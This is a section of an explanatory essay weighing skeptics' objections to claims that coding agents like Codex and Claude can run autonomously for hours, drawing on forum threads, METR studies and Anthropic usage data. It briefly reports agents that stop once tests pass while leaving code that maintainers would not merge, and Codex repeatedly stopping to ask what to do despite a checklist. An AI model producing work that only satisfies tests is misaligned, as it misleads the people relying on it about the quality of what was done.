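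## The skeptics' objections and the evidence from longer runs

An agent that can run for seven hours can replace hours of an engineer's work only if such runs are fairly common, the code is good enough to keep, the agent needs little help, and the engineer saves time overall. Skeptics have questioned whether each of these conditions is met, mostly while arguing about other claims of this kind.

### Who objected, and to what

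Few people criticized the seven-hour claim. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, wertyk's post, *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, drew 143 comments, hardly any of which mentioned the seven hours. One user, apigalore, complained that Codex often stopped to ask what to do next, even with a checklist, and then quoted OpenAI's sentence about seven hours. The complaint was about the version of Codex already in use, and apigalore may have quoted the sentence out of hope rather than doubt. Another user, codehead, wrote that Codex had abandoned porting a JavaScript tool to Rust, a faster programming language, as too complex. Willison repeated the seven-hour figure without questioning it.

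Two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reported the company's claim that the model had run for 30 hours with minimal oversight while building an entire application. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which summarizes an article in The Verge, reports that the model built a workplace chat program and stopped when it had completed the task.

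Some readers took the 30-hour figure as a measure of task difficulty. *We are on an exponential curve*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared it directly with METR's estimates and concluded that the length of autonomous tasks had at least doubled. A commenter replied that the claim described continued effort, "not actual successful performance on carefully measured tasks".

*t14n's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, contains a similar discussion of Anthropic's 30-hour claim. One commenter argued that people can only picture "30 hours" as hours of human work, and that even GPT-4 would stay coherent for 30 hours if run slowly enough. The same objection applies to OpenAI's seven hours. A second commenter replied that endurance and difficulty are separate, so a short time horizon would not make Anthropic untrustworthy. METR later put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's model at 1 hour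 53 minutes, so readers who took the claim as 30 hours of human work greatly overestimated the model.

The person who started the thread defended Anthropic by arguing that the figure came from a customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* does quote a customer who credits the model with "30+ hours of autonomous coding", but Nolan also attributes the claim to Anthropic itself.

A token count helps address the worry about slowness. In early 2026, OpenAI reported that Codex used about 13 million tokens in a run of about 25 hours. That averages more than 140 tokens per second, so the agent was not just running slowly, although the total probably includes text that it reread many times. Published accounts differ on how many lines of code it wrote. The total is well below the 32 million tokens that METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for each attempt. If the two counts are comparable, a day-long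 run need not use more computation than METR's tests allow.

### How typical the run was

OpenAI chose its own example and did not say how many attempts it took. The newsletter Every reported a much shorter run in its launch-day review, Shipper's *GPT-5 Codex Can Code for 35 Minutes Straight*, whose headline adds "If You Ask Nicely". Thirty-five minutes is a twelfth of seven hours, though one reviewer's tests don't establish an upper limit.

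Anthropic had already reported a seven-hour run for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as Slashdot notes. That makes it more believable that agents of that generation could work for this long, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, was choosing an example to promote its own model.

Seven-hour runs are very rare in ordinary use. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes in January 2026, less than a ninth of seven hours. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

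The Hacker News user dmbche, commenting on Anthropic's study, called it cherry-picking to judge progress by the top thousandth of turns. But Anthropic also published the median and said that nearly every percentile below the 99th had stayed about the same. So the most ambitious users let their agents run for longer, while most people's experience barely changed. This doesn't show that the agents couldn't have run for longer, since most requests don't need hours of work, and Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

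Friel's later 12-hour job, demonstrated in the talk that OpenAI transcribed, is better evidence that the overnight run was not a fluke. OpenAI builds its software with Bazel and uses a program called Bazel Diff to work out which projects it needs to rebuild after a change. The dating company Match Group wrote Bazel Diff in Kotlin. Friel asked Codex to rewrite it in Rust, starting from an empty folder and aiming for complete compatibility. Friel estimated that an engineer might need weeks to build and check the new version.

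While preparing, Friel ran four or five copies of the job in parallel, and said that over 75% of the tests succeeded from a single prompt. Friel didn't give the exact number of runs, but if four of five succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 28% to 99%. Friel also didn't define success, though the version Friel published on GitHub passed its automatic checks. All the runs attempted the same job, so they don't show how Codex would do on other projects. Friel also used a modified harness and models newer than GPT-5-Codex.

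Willison, who doesn't work for OpenAI, used Codex to port JustHTML, a library for reading web pages, in four and a half hours. His port and Friel's rewrite make long, successful runs look repeatable for at least one kind of work, translating an existing program. Codehead's failed port was also this kind of work, but it used an earlier version of Codex.

### Whether the code was good enough to keep

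An agent can stop once the tests pass, but tests cover only part of what a project needs. Friel merged the change from the overnight run, which answers this objection for that run. METR consulted open-source maintainers to find out how often the objection applies in general.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to try to resolve issues from SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents used five models, including GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change.

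METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. On average, these adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

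Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models, though the further training that produced GPT-5-Codex may have improved this.

The study put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. But when METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues, they found a valid change for only one issue.

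The changes in this study were much smaller than Friel's. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with roughly 500 for the overnight run. An earlier METR review used 18 tasks closer in size to Friel's, with human solutions that averaged more than 500 lines. METR examined four of the agent's changes that passed the tests, and none was ready to merge. Four is too few for a firm conclusion, because even if 35% of such changes were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 18% of the time. The agent in that review also used an older model.

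Friel's merge is weaker evidence than a blind review, because Friel had asked for the change and knew an agent had written it. The 68% figure also shows how much the outcome of a review depends on the reviewer, so another engineer might have asked for revisions even if the work was good.

The largest projects are harder for outsiders to judge. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that a large group of agents had worked for about a week on a web browser and written more than a million lines of code. Developers who downloaded the code found that it did not compile, and accused Cursor of implying a success it had not shown. Cursor later fixed the build. The agents had produced something real, but readers could not tell from the length of the run or the amount of code whether the browser worked. Outsiders could find the fault within days because Cursor, unlike OpenAI,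 had published its code.

### How much people contributed

An agent that works through the night still depends on people to set the goal, provide a way to check progress and review the result. In the Bazel Diff rewrite, the existing program supplied most of this. Friel told Codex to test its new version against the original, and credited Bazel Diff's developers with the hard work of specifying what the software should do. A team that wants a new product has no existing program to copy.

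The rewrite also showed that an agent can lack information a person has. Friel developed the program on a Mac, while GitHub ran its checks on Linux, and differences between the two caused problems in some attempts. Codex couldn't see the results on GitHub, and Friel later wondered whether it would have fixed the problems by itself with access to those results.

On the other hand, agents now need less prompting from people to keep going. During the live demonstration, Codex stopped after about 20 minutes and listed what it had done and what remained. Friel's helper agent then restated the goal, and Codex went back to work. In September, apigalore had been doing this by hand, typing "continue". A small addition to the harness can therefore turn many short runs into a long one without changing the model, which weakens the objection that people must constantly push the agent along.

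People still step in often. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Across all users, newcomers let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context.

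In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that sessions succeeded more often when the user had more expertise in the subject. Friel is a professional engineer who has contributed to compilers and cryptography libraries, so he may have given Codex an unusually well-chosen problem.

### Whether it saved time

METR's best-known result on this question is that AI slowed experienced developers down. In early 2025 it recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and split large projects into pieces of an hour or two (*Measuring the impact of early 2025 AI*). METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) contrasts this slowdown with the rapid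 gains on benchmarks and argues that the two kinds of measurement reward different things.

The trial is now mostly of historical interest. According to Platformer, the developers mainly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5, a model more than a year older than GPT-5-Codex. They also worked alongside the AI on short tasks rather than leaving an agent to run overnight.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates.

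METR's trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided issues that would take a person 20 hours but AI only two, the sort of job OpenAI's claim is about. METR also had trouble timing people who worked on something else while an agent was running.

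Other methods give larger but less reliable figures:

- In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two can differ because people use AI for extras, such as an interactive dashboard, that they would not otherwise have built.
- METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) put the savings of seven staff members at 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they did with Claude Code. Epoch AI notes that the language model's time estimates in this method were within a factor of two to three of human ones. At the low end, an error that large could turn a saving into a loss.
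- Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

The only evidence for GPT-5-Codex itself is anecdotal. The blog post *Experiences with GPT-5-Codex* estimates that one complicated refactoring would have taken more than ten times as long without the model, but reports that Codex was less effective for some other tasks. In Friel's talk, Romain Huet, who heads developer experience at OpenAI, said that engineers who use Codex submit 70% more changes on average, and that over 92% of the technical staff use it. If the 70% figure comes from comparing users with the few who don't use Codex, the two groups may do quite different work.

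An overnight run can save an engineer time even if the agent is slower than a person, because the engineer is asleep. Whether it does depends on how long the engineer spends writing the request and reviewing the results, including those of failed runs. If a change would take eight hours by hand and each attempt takes one hour of the engineer's time, the attempts save time on average when more than one in eight succeeds. At the 28% success rate for a seven-hour task on GPT-5's curve, each attempt would save an average of 2.2 hours of manual work for the hour spent. If reviewing 500 lines of difficult code took three hours, the engineer would lose time on average. Friel did not say how long the review took.
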